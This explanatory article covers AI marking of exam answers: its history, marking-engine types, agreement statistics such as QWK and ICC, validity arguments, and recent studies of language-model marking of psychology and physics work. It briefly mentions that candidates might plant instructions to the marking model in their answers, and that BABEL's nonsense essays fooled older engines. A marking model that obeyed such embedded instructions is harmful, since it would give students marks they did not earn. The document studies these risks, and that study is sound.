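# Automatic marking of exam and quiz answers by AI: reliability requirements and failure modes

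## How machines mark exam answers

Automatic marking is the use of software to award points to students' answers in exams, tests and quizzes. Software has long marked multiple-choice questions by comparing each choice with a key, which is simple. Constructed responses, which students write or draw themselves, are harder to mark. They include a sentence about osmosis, a worked calculation or an essay. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020) defines the practice as scoring open-ended questions "by mimicking human scoring". Much of the appeal is saving money. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) puts the cost of marking the state samples of the main US national assessment in reading and mathematics at $2.5 million, or about $8 per student.

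Human markers work from a rubric, a set of written rules for awarding marks that British exam boards call a mark scheme. Each part that a marker judges separately is a criterion. Rubrics differ in how much judgement they leave to the marker. *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper by Joanna Williamson from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes three designs. An objective scheme has a single right answer. A points-based scheme gives credit for each listed element the marker finds. Under a levels-based scheme, the marker picks the description that best fits the answer, then chooses a mark within that level's range. Markers need much more judgement for a long essay than for checking whether an answer contains the word "oxygen", where senior examiners have already decided which misspellings to accept and almost no judgement is left.

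A mark is the number of points an answer earns. A grade is the band, or the pass or fail, that an exam board later assigns based on a student's marks. Markers for A levels and GCSEs, the main school exams in England, assign marks without considering what grade the work deserves, according to Cambridge Assessment's *A simple guide to marking and grading*. An assessment is high-stakes when its result affects progression, a qualification, admission or a school's rating. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025) write in *Technology-Based Assessment* that high-stakes decisions are often hard to reverse, so an error that a teacher can correct after a weekly quiz may stay with a student after a final exam.

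### History

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he separated "trins", the qualities a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words, from "proxes", things a computer could count that tend to accompany those qualities. Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards. A program measured 30 proxes in each essay, including commas, spelling errors and average word length, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the combined judgement of four teachers. The prediction correlated with that judgement at 0.71. Page then used weights from one set of essays to mark 138 others. Among the four teachers and the computer, any two sets of marks correlated at between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page called the five indistinguishable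 for practical purposes. He acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. He then put the project aside because, as he told Education Week (1995), "the world was not yet ready for it": students wrote in longhand and nobody had a personal computer.

Page revived the program in the 1990s, and commercial rivals followed, including e-rater, which the US testing organisation ETS first used commercially in 1999. Typed answers became plentiful once school tests moved to computers. Oregon, Virginia and a few other states began pilots around 2000, and Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that states would deliver 85% of their accountability tests for grades 3 to 8 online by 2015–16. According to Lorié and Dadey, large testing programmes have used marking engines trained on human-marked answers for at least two decades. The testing company Cambium has used language models in its engine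 since 2020. These models learn from large amounts of text, and Cambium adapts them to sort answers into marks. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then popularised a different method, giving a general-purpose model the rubric and asking it for a mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) explain that this method is appealing because nobody has to handcraft features like Page's proxies any more.

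The best-known critic of the older engines was Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT and died in November 2025. He argued that they reward length and showy vocabulary. In 2012 he showed that long, pretentious essays could get higher marks from e-rater than well-written ones. Two years later he and students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, which generates nonsense essays, and reported that marking engines rated them highly. Page's own figures make Perelman's criticism plausible. Teachers' judgement correlated at 0.51 with average word length and at 0.32 with essay length, so a program built to predict that judgement had good statistical grounds for crediting both. Human markers share some of the blame. In 2005 Perelman had found a strong link between length and mark in sample SAT essays marked by people. Unlike an engine that counts only surface features, though, a person can notice that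 a long essay is gibberish. Perelman also wrote reports for an Australian teachers' union against machine marking of the essays in NAPLAN, the national school tests, and these strongly influenced the decision in January 2018 to abandon that plan.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest marking software applies a rule, such as giving one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" and none to anyone else. Williamson distinguishes four other kinds of system.

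A feature-based engine works as Page's did but uses far more features, perhaps 1,500. Because designers choose the features, they can leave out essay length even where including it would bring the engine's marks closer to human marks. An expert can follow how the remaining features combine into a mark.

A neural network trained on marked answers learns its own features and combines them through many layers of adjustable numbers. These features may mean nothing to a human reader.

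A fine-tuned language model first learns general patterns of language from a huge body of text. Its builders then train it further on human-marked answers until it can mark new ones.

A prompted general model gets no such training. Its prompt (the text it replies to) contains the rubric and sometimes a few marked examples, and its reply includes the mark.

| System | Same answer, same mark every time? | Can an expert trace how the mark arose? | Who controls the training data? |
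|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | The engine's builders |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | Yes | No | The network's builders |
| Fine-tuned language model | Not necessarily | No | The builders control the marked answers; the original model's developer controls the rest |
| Prompted general model | Not necessarily | No | The model's developer |

Software trained on marked answers learns the rubric only through the marks that people gave. *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, lists this among the reasons to distrust machine marks. Human markers are supposed to compare each answer with the rubric, but the software looks for whatever best predicts their marks, so it can learn their biases along with their standards. Giving a model the rubric in a prompt is only a limited safeguard, because the rubric does not become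 part of the model and nobody can tell from the model which features of an answer produced the mark. The model's biases come from its general training data, which the exam board cannot inspect.

Lorié and Dadey write that testing programmes configure their models to always give identical answers identical marks, and they treat this as a condition of operational use. Williamson cites evidence that language models can vary from run to run even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and notes that companies may update a model without announcing it. These accounts are compatible if consistency depends on who runs the software. A testing agency can get close to full repeatability if it keeps a fixed copy of a model on its own machines and uses it only to classify answers. An exam board that sends answers to a company's public service depends on that company for consistent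 marking. Lorié and Dadey reject the use of public services for state tests anyway, because of student privacy and test security.

A major advantage of the prompted model is that it can be used on a question nobody has answered before. English exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out first, as Williamson points out, so they have no marked answers on which to train an engine in advance. A test that reuses its tasks year after year can build such an engine.

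### One answer from script to grade

Suppose a four-mark biology question asks why a cylinder of potato shrinks when left in strong salt solution for an hour. The rubric awards one mark each for stating that water leaves the potato cells, that this is osmosis, that the water moves from the weaker solution to the stronger, and that it passes through a partially permeable membrane. A candidate writes, "Water comes out of the potato by osmosis because its saltier outside. It goes through the permeable membrane." A strict examiner would probably give three marks, withholding the fourth because the answer omits the word "partially".

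Most candidates in England still write by hand, so exam boards scan their scripts. Boards typically split scripts into single questions, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025). Faint pencil may not show up in the scan, and if an answer continues on a spare page, that part may be lost.

**Transcription or direct image input.** Handwriting-recognition software can turn the image into text for a language model to mark. Newer recognition software also uses language models, and Williamson warns that these may replace what the student wrote with something more common, "correct" an apparent error, or transcribe the same image differently on different occasions. For example, because "partially permeable membrane" is a stock phrase in biology, the software might supply the missing word and gain the candidate a fourth mark for something that is not on the page. Alternatively,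 a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can mark the image directly. It can make the same misreading, and without a transcript the error is hard to spot.

Software assembles a prompt from the question, a reference answer, the rubric, the candidate's answer and an instruction about the form of the reply. The usual weakness is a gap in the rubric, such as no ruling on whether "saltier outside" earns the mark for the direction of movement. Human examiners settle such cases at standardisation, the training before marking begins. If the prompt omits their rulings, the model has to decide. A candidate might also include an instruction to the marking software in the answer.

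**Mark and reason.** The model returns a mark for each criterion with a short justification, such as three out of four because the answer does not describe the membrane as partially permeable. The mark may be wrong, or may change on a second run. The justification can also mislead. The reasoning a model reports need not match the process that produced its output, so a sensible justification is poor evidence that the mark is sound.

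A separate program extracts the mark from an agreed place in the AI's reply and saves it in a database. The program may find no mark, two marks, or an impossible mark, such as five out of four.

**Total.** The program adds up the marks for the whole paper. If it treats a missing mark as zero, a student loses marks because of a formatting fault. Small errors in the same direction also add up across questions.

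**Grade.** The exam board sets the grade boundaries after marking, using data about this year's and earlier students and senior examiners' reading of scripts near the likely boundaries. A one-mark error can change a student's grade if their total is near a boundary, but not if it is in the middle of a band. Boards move the boundaries when a paper proves harder or easier than the last. If a machine took two marks off every script, the paper would look harder and the boundaries would tend to fall, which would partly offset the error. Moving the boundaries cannot correct an error that affects only some scripts, such as one that depends on handwriting.

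### The roles a machine can take

The damage a wrong mark does depends on how the mark is used and whether a person checks it. When a machine is the sole marker, the student receives the machine's mark and no person looks at the answer. Ofqual (2024) rules this out for the qualifications it regulates.

A machine may instead mark first, with people checking some or all of its work. Checking everything saves no effort, and a reviewer who sees the machine's mark may shift their own towards it. Checking a sample takes less work, but Williamson leaves open whether people must re-mark every script if a reviewer finds a bad mark that nobody can explain. A third option is to send human markers only the answers the machine is likely to get wrong. Some candidates then receive a human mark and others a machine mark, in effect under slightly different criteria.

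When a machine serves as second marker, it and a human marker each mark every answer without seeing the other's mark, and the exam board averages or adds the two marks. If the two marks differ widely, the answer may go to another person.

The most cautious way to use a machine is to check human markers. The human mark stands unless the machine's differs by more than a set amount, in which case a second person marks the answer, or the marker goes back for training. Exam boards already have a way to catch examiners who mark inaccurately on screen. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes "seeding", in which senior examiners agree marks for selected answers and the board inserts these answers at random into each examiner's work. Seeds test the examiner on only a few answers, and most scripts never get a second human marker. A machine could check every answer, and its mistakes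 would mostly waste a reviewer's time. It would still miss any error that it and the examiner both made.

A machine's official role in marking does not always match its role in practice. Williamson cites a legal argument that a machine is the decision-maker whenever a person implements its output automatically. On that view, an examiner who has thirty seconds for each script and approves whatever mark appears on the screen provides no check on the machine.

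## What measurement theory requires of a mark

The examiner who gives the potato answer three marks out of four might give it two at the end of a long day, and a colleague might give it four. Reliability is how consistently an answer would get the same mark from another marker or on another occasion. Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a mark.

Classical test theory, the traditional way to think about reliability, splits every mark into two parts. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes this as

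X = T + ε

where X is the mark that a marker gave, T is the answer's true score and ε is that marker's error. The true score is the average mark the answer would get from everyone who might have marked it. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(ε))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely marks spread around their average. If errors have the same variance as true scores, reliability is 0.5.

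The "true" score, T, includes any bias that all the markers share. If every marker in the pool gives extra credit for long words, that credit becomes part of T and the formula treats it as signal. High reliability therefore does not establish validity. A program that awards one mark for every hundred words is perfectly reliable, but its marks don't measure whether a student understands osmosis. Other cases are harder to detect because two markers can reach the same mark from quite different evidence, as Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*.

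Validity depends on reliability because random error limits how strongly marks can correlate with anything else. Uto shows that this limit is the square root of the reliability, so at a reliability of 0.5, marks cannot correlate above 0.71 even with the true scores.

### QWK, MAE and ICC

Suppose two examiners mark ten answers to the potato question without seeing each other's marks.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
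|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second examiner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They agree on seven answers, differ by one mark on answers 3 and 6, and differ by two marks on answer 9.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference, whichever way it goes:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of answers, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two marks for answer i. Here it is (1 + 1 + 2)/10, or 0.4 marks. MAE is easy to understand because it is in marks, but it does not reveal whether the examiners can tell good answers from bad. Two examiners who gave every answer two marks would have an MAE of zero.

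Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the examiners' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

observed disagreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

chance disagreement = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − bⱼ)²

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the gap between two examiners' marks, so a two-mark gap counts four times as much as a one-mark gap. It estimates the disagreement expected by chance by pairing every mark the first examiner gave with every mark the second gave, regardless of which answers they belong to. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

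For the ten answers, the observed disagreement is (1 + 1 + 4)/10, or 0.6. Answer 9 contributes two-thirds of it. Each examiner gave 0 once, 1 twice, 2 four times, 3 twice and 4 once. Of the 100 possible pairs of marks, 26 match, 40 differ by one mark, 24 by two, 8 by three and 2 by four. The squared differences add up to 40 + 96 + 72 + 32 = 240, so the chance disagreement is 240/100, or 2.4. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.6/2.4 = 0.75.

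The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers rather than from markers or repeated runs. It has several versions. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, use ICC(2,1) to compare repeated runs of the same model:

ICC(2,1) = (A − E) / (A + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

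In this formula, k is the number of markers or runs, and A, R and E are mean squares, a standard way of dividing up variation. A is large when some answers score much higher than others, R is large when some markers or runs are more generous than others, and E measures the remaining inconsistency. For the two examiners, A is 2.33, R is 0 and E is 0.33, so the ICC is 0.77, close to the QWK. The two statistics are usually close when there are two markers and many answers.

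Marks can change between runs even when the ICC is high. Tonmoy and colleagues ran three models five times each on 291 rubric criteria, with the randomness setting turned up. The ICCs were between 0.79 and 0.87, yet between 50% and 64% of the criteria did not get the same mark in all five runs. The ICCs were high because the changes between runs were small compared with the differences in quality between answers.

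QWK also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose that on an easy question a human gives nine answers four marks and one answer three, and a machine does the same but picks a different answer for the three. They agree on eight answers out of ten and never differ by more than a mark. But the observed disagreement is 0.2 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.18, so QWK is −0.11, worse than chance. Something similar happened with a fisheries question in the study by Tonmoy and colleagues, where the best single model had a QWK of 0.27 although its average error was about an eighth of a mark.

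Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how generous a marker is. Suppose human marks for an essay out of 20 have an SD of 3, and a machine gives every essay exactly two marks fewer than the human did. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the two sets of marks rise and fall together. QWK does take account of severity, a marker's tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work. An equivalent formula in RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the manual for ETS's software for checking marking engines, makes this clear:

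QWK = 2 cov(M, H) / (var(M) + var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²)

M stands for the machine's marks, H for the human's, and cov for covariance, which measures how much the two sets of marks vary together. For the severe machine, QWK is 18/(9 + 9 + 4), or 0.82. That still looks like strong agreement, even though the machine took two marks off every student. If the human marks had an SD of 1, the same machine would have a QWK of only 0.33.

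QWK also depends on the numbers used to label the scale. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives an example with three answers, which one marker scores 1, 2 and 3 and another scores 2, 1 and 3. QWK is 0.50. If both markers give the third answer a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, although they disagree as much as before.

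### The usual thresholds

The best-known pass marks for marking software come from three researchers at ETS, David Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). They set three kinds of limit:

- QWK between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the machine's average mark minus the human average, divided by the SD of the marks, should be no more than 0.15 in either direction. For each subgroup of candidates the limit is 0.10.

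The limits work better together than alone. The severe machine passes the first limit with a QWK of 0.82, but its standardised mean difference of −2/3 is more than four times the allowed size.

Researchers still use the 0.70 threshold for language models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) treats values above 0.70 as acceptable and values above 0.80 as strong. The justification for 0.70 is weak. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a value of 0.70 means that the marking model accounts for roughly half of the variance in marks, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. That arithmetic holds for a correlation, but not for QWK, which can be much lower than the correlation for the same marks. It also doesn't explain why half is enough or take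 account of how many students would get the wrong grade, which is surely what a threshold for a high-stakes exam should be based on. The limits of 0.10 and 0.15 have clear purposes, but they are judgements about how much loss is tolerable. On a paper where marks have an SD of 10, a machine could mark students 1.5 marks too low on average and stay within the 0.15 limit.

Many later users also apply the thresholds more broadly than intended. Williamson and colleagues wrote them for high-stakes tests in which a machine complements human marking. A machine that meets them may be a reasonable second marker, with a person's mark to balance its own, but the thresholds were not meant to show that it could mark alone.

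Doewes and colleagues show that a system can easily pass the QWK threshold without improving. They trained simple models on ASAP, a public collection of essays that two people had each marked. For the first essay question, a model trained to predict the average of the two human marks had a QWK of 0.66, a fail. The same kind of model reached 0.74, a pass, when it was trained on the same essays and human marks to predict the sum instead of the average.

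Casabianca and colleagues explore an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine's marks with the true scores of classical test theory instead of with one person's marks:

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / var(T)

Nobody can observe T, but if at least some answers have two human marks, researchers can estimate the size of human error and subtract it, so noisy human marking doesn't count against the machine. PRMSE can contradict the older measures. On one item, QWK was 0.86 and the standardised mean difference was 0.01, both comfortable passes, but PRMSE was 0.25, which indicates poor prediction of the true scores. As of 2023, PRMSE had no accepted threshold because there was little or no research on how its value relates to students' results.

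The subgroup limit exists because a machine can be right on average and still mark one group too severely. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, after e-rater's average marks had differed notably from human averages for certain demographic groups. RSMTool no longer uses the original subgroup calculation because it was too sensitive to how the marks were distributed. The software now converts both sets of marks to a common scale across all candidates, then compares the machine with the humans within each group. Because the conversion removes any fault that all candidates share, this measure detects a machine that takes two marks off second-language writers alone but misses one that takes two marks off everybody. An exam board therefore needs the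 overall comparison too.

### The human benchmark

Human markers often fall short of these standards. Corsi and colleagues collect some of the older British figures. Dracup (1997) found that correlations between first and second markers in psychology degrees ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units and were lower for optional ones. Laming (1990) found correlations between 0.47 and 0.72 for pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers blind. Reviews of marking in higher education report correlations across almost the whole plausible range, depending on the task, the subject and the number of students.

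With a range this wide, "as good as a human" means little unless we know which humans and which task. If two markers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the correlation between their marks equals the reliability of a single marker. Under these assumptions, error accounts for 7% of the variance in one person's marks when the correlation is 0.93, and 53% when it is 0.47.

Joanna Williamson notes that an exam board may want a machine to replicate human marking, including its flaws, to predict the results of human marking, to complement human judgement or to improve on it, and that each aim needs different evidence.

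**Matching one marker.** A machine can agree with human marks better than humans agree with each other, as developers often report, and still mark no better than a single person. This can happen when it is compared with the average of two human marks, which is less noisy than one mark. In Uto's analysis of ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, two markers from a pool of 26 marked each essay on six traits. The QWK between them averaged 0.50, so the reliability of one marker was about 0.5. Averaging two markers halves the error variance, which raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A perfect machine, one that always gave the true score, would agree with that average at √0.67, or 0.82. A machine as erratic as one human would agree with it at √(0.5 × 0.67), or 0.58, which is still higher than the human-human figure of 0.50.

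On the ASAP essays, where human markers agree more closely, the corresponding averages are 0.75 between humans, 0.81 for a machine as inconsistent as one human, and 0.93 for a perfect machine. A QWK of 0.70 would therefore be good on ELLIPSE but mediocre on ASAP. Uto's ceilings assume that markers' errors are independent. If markers share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the real ceiling may be lower.

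A machine can closely copy one person's marking habits. Tonmoy and colleagues trained a model on 1,483 marks from course examiners, and its agreement with the examiners' marks on new answers was 0.73. Agreement among the examiners and two independent lecturers, who had the rubric but had not studied the examiners' past marks, averaged 0.55. The model had learned these examiners' standard, which may not be the right one. For a public exam, a better target is the mark that a group of senior examiners would agree on, as in seeding.

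Agreement with human markers is not a good test of whether a machine marks better than they do, because the machine would disagree with them both when it corrected their mistakes and when it made its own. Telling these cases apart requires either a review of the disagreements, ideally by a panel that doesn't know which mark came from the machine, or a comparison of both sets of marks with an independent measure of the same ability. A high QWK against human marks does not by itself support a developer's claim to have surpassed human markers.

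### From an answer to a decision

In *An argument-based approach to validity* (1992), the American measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that anyone who wants to use a test result should build an argument for it. They should state the claims that lead from a student's answers to a decision, find evidence for each, and look hard for the argument's weakest point. Kane's later work sets out a chain of claims with four main links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The chain would apply, for example, when a college admits students to a nursing course based on their grade in a biology paper that includes the potato question.

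The scoring claim is that a mark of three out of four reflects the quality of the answer as the rubric defines it. Evidence for this claim includes a sound rubric, agreement with expert markers, and tests of whether irrelevant features such as length or handwriting change the mark. Agreement statistics alone are not enough, since a machine may agree with experts on ordinary answers for reasons that don't hold for unusual ones.

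Generalisation is the inference from a student's marks on one paper to the marks they would get on other papers of the same kind, with other markers on other days. It requires studies of reliability across questions, papers and markers. For a machine marker, it also requires repeated runs, and fresh checks whenever the developer changes the model. Perfect consistency on a single question is not enough, because the student may happen to have revised that topic.

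The extrapolation claim is that students who do well on such papers know more biology outside the exam hall. Evidence might come from laboratory work, coursework or results in later courses. This claim is easy to overlook when a machine starts marking an established exam, because the board may already have such evidence, but that evidence was based on human marks. If the machine gives more credit for fluent prose and less for correct biology than human markers do, its marks could agree fairly well with theirs and still predict laboratory work less well.

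The last claim is that the decision to admit students above a certain grade and reject those below it is justified. The college needs evidence that the boundary is sensible, that few students fall on the wrong side of it, and that the results are fair to different groups. It also has to consider consequences, including whether students start writing for the machine once they know it is marking them.

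Williamson and colleagues ask for evidence along the whole chain: a match between what the software can do and what the test is for, agreement with human marks, association with independent measures, stable performance across tasks, and a study of the consequences for candidates and subgroups. Success at one link cannot make up for failure at another. Joanna Williamson adds that more evidence is needed as the stakes and the machine's influence on the result increase, so software that marks alone needs a stronger case than software that checks human markers.

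### Near a pass mark

The effect of marking error is clearest at a grade boundary. Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100, and errors in the total follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an SD of 5. A student who deserves 63 fails if the error lowers the total by more than 3 marks, or 0.6 of an SD, which has a 27% chance of happening. A student who deserves 57 has the same chance of passing.

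An SD of 5 is not an extravagant assumption. A paper with 25 questions would produce it if the error on each question had an SD of one mark and the errors were independent, because independent errors partly cancel and their combined SD grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Errors in the same direction do not cancel. If the machine is too severe by an average of just 0.08 marks per question, the student loses two marks overall, and the chance of failing changes a good deal:

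| Mark the student deserves | Chance of falling below 60, random error only | Chance if marking is also two marks too severe |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 66% |
| 63 | 27% | 42% |
| 65 | 16% | 27% |
| 70 | 2% | 5% |

These risks can exist even when reliability looks respectable. If candidates' marks have an SD of 10, an error SD of 5 means a reliability of 0.75. (In the university coursework that Corsi and colleagues studied, the SD of marks ranged from 6.8 to 11.2.) With the same SD of marks and a reliability of 0.93, the top of Dracup's range, the student who deserves 63 would still fail about 13% of the time. At 0.47, the bottom of the range, that student would fail about 34% of the time.

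How much one badly marked question matters depends on its weight. The item that Casabianca and colleagues studied most closely was worth two of the 43 marks on its test, so even a useless marker could change a student's total by at most two marks. Bad marking of an essay worth half the marks could change the total far more.

A second marker helps if the two markers err independently. Averaging their marks cuts the SD of the error from 5 to about 3.5, and the chance of wrongly failing the student who deserves 63 from 27% to 20%. Asking the same model twice helps much less, because the second run repeats the model's consistent errors. Models from different companies may not err independently either, since Corsi and colleagues found that three leading models shared much of their error.

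## Comparisons of machine marks with human marks

Most evidence on machine marking comes from studies that take answers people have already marked, have a machine mark them again, and measure how closely the two sets of marks agree. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2025) reviews 42 studies of this and related kinds from 2023 to 2025. Most of them tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, often on small convenience samples. The models often came close to human markers on short answers and did worse on long or open-ended work. In one study of short university answers, GPT-4 reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.6 in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but the difference between short answers and essays still appears in studies of much newer ones.

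### Psychology assignments at three universities

Corsi and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison on long written work. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked as part of students' degrees. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, and those from the other two universities were coursework, including essays, research reports and case studies. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100. The models saw no marked examples, much as when a lecturer asks a chatbot to mark an essay. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

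| University | Assignments in the test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Best combination of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.282 | 0.345 |

The figures are QWKs, and none reaches the usual threshold of 0.70. Over the whole test set, each model's marks differed from the human marks by a little more than seven marks on average, and each model gave the same degree class as the human marker for only 42% to 44% of assignments. Agreement on rank order was better at Cambridge, where GPT-5.4's marks correlated with human marks at 0.67, well inside the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that Dracup found for pairs of human markers in psychology. The best single-model correlations at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, 0.46 and 0.43,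 are just below that range.

All three models also showed compression, meaning that they drew marks towards the middle of the scale. Their average marks were all close to 61, and the error depended heavily on where an assignment stood:

| Human mark | Average machine error, in marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First class) | −11.9 |

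When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. This matters most to students who might fail and those who might get a First.

Some of this compression would appear even if the machine always gave the true score. A human mark of 75 probably includes some error in the student's favour, so the true score would tend to be lower. A ten-mark gap between human marks would shrink to ten times the reliability of those marks. If reliability here lies within Dracup's range, a perfect marker would put the two assignments between 4.7 and 9.3 marks apart. The models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart, so they probably cause much of the compression themselves, but the error table still overstates their errors.

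### Shared errors

Averaging several models, as an exam board might average two human markers, may not fix these errors. Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the three models, and none reliably beat the best single model. Averaging was still a useful safeguard, because the best model differed between universities and a board would not know in advance which to choose.

Averaging the models' marks helped little because the models tended to be wrong about the same assignments. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first model's mark is right.

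It is hard to tell how much of this shared error comes from the models, because each assignment had only one human mark, which the university had moderated. If that mark was too high, three perfect markers would all give lower marks, and the analysis would count this as a shared error. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate human error from machine error. To do so, they would have needed several independent human marks for each assignment.

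Random variation between runs explains very little of the models' error. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.968 for GPT-5.4 and at least 0.998 for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4 gave the same degree class in all five runs for 87% of assignments, Claude for 98% and Gemini for 99%. Each model tended to repeat one figure when stating its confidence, and higher confidence did not go with smaller errors.

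Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct the marks afterwards. Adding a fixed 3.9 marks to each of Claude's marks worked fairly well, raising its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cutting its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Compression was harder to correct. Stretching Claude's marks until they were as spread out as the human marks raised QWK further, to 0.49, but the average error rose to 7.6 because stretching magnifies mistakes along with real differences. If two equally good essays got 60 and 64, doubling the spread would put them eight marks apart. An exam board that looked only at QWK would have chosen the stretched marks, even though they were further from the human marks on average than Claude's original marks.

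### Prompts and rubrics

The 27 prompts in the study covered every combination of three choices, each with three options. The prompt included no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric. It omitted the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with a warning that language models tend to compress marks. The model had to give a mark straight away, make a judgement on each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

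The choice of prompt mattered a lot for Gemini and hardly at all for GPT-5.4. Gemini's root-mean-square error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across prompts, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7, and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. This measure is similar to mean absolute error (MAE) but gives large errors more weight.

The full rubric made no real difference to Claude's or GPT-5.4's marks and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. Telling the models the usual distribution of marks cut Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a mark each, but it lowered GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low, by another 0.9. The warning about compression did not improve any model's marks and made Claude's slightly worse.

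No prompt was best for all three models, and the best prompt for a given model changed from one university to another. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. This difference may be partly due to chance, since the Cambridge comparison used only 27 assignments. An exam board with a small trial set would have the same problem, and might well choose a prompt that had done best only by chance.

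### Features of the writing

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary and its spelling errors. Human marks were reliably associated with five of these features, while the weighted average of the machine marks was reliably associated with 20. A regression on the university and six summaries of the features explained 11% of the variation in human marks and between 32% and 37% of the variation in each model's marks.

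Human error accounts for some of this difference, because nothing about the writing can predict random noise, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. Even if 53% of the variation in human marks were noise, the top of Dracup's range, the features would explain only about 24% of the rest.

The features that predicted machine marks more strongly than human marks, such as rich vocabulary, mostly predicted human marks too. Length and density of information predicted both sets of marks about equally. Sentence complexity predicted every model's marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks. These associations don't establish that a student could gain marks by writing longer sentences. The pattern was weaker at Nottingham, where fewer than half of the features predicted machine marks more strongly than human marks.

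### Why agreement depends on the task

The psychology results could mean that language models mark poorly in general, or only that they mark long essays poorly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked answers to physics questions, physics essays and scientific plots. Only the first three models marked the plots, because the other two could not take images.

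| Work | Amount | Rank correlation between each model and human marks |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution supplied | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 1,151 answers | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions with the correct solution | 1,151 answers | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same questions with a false solution | 1,151 answers | 0.59 to 0.74 |
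| Short essays, with or without guidance | 55 scripts of five essays | −0.10 to 0.15 |
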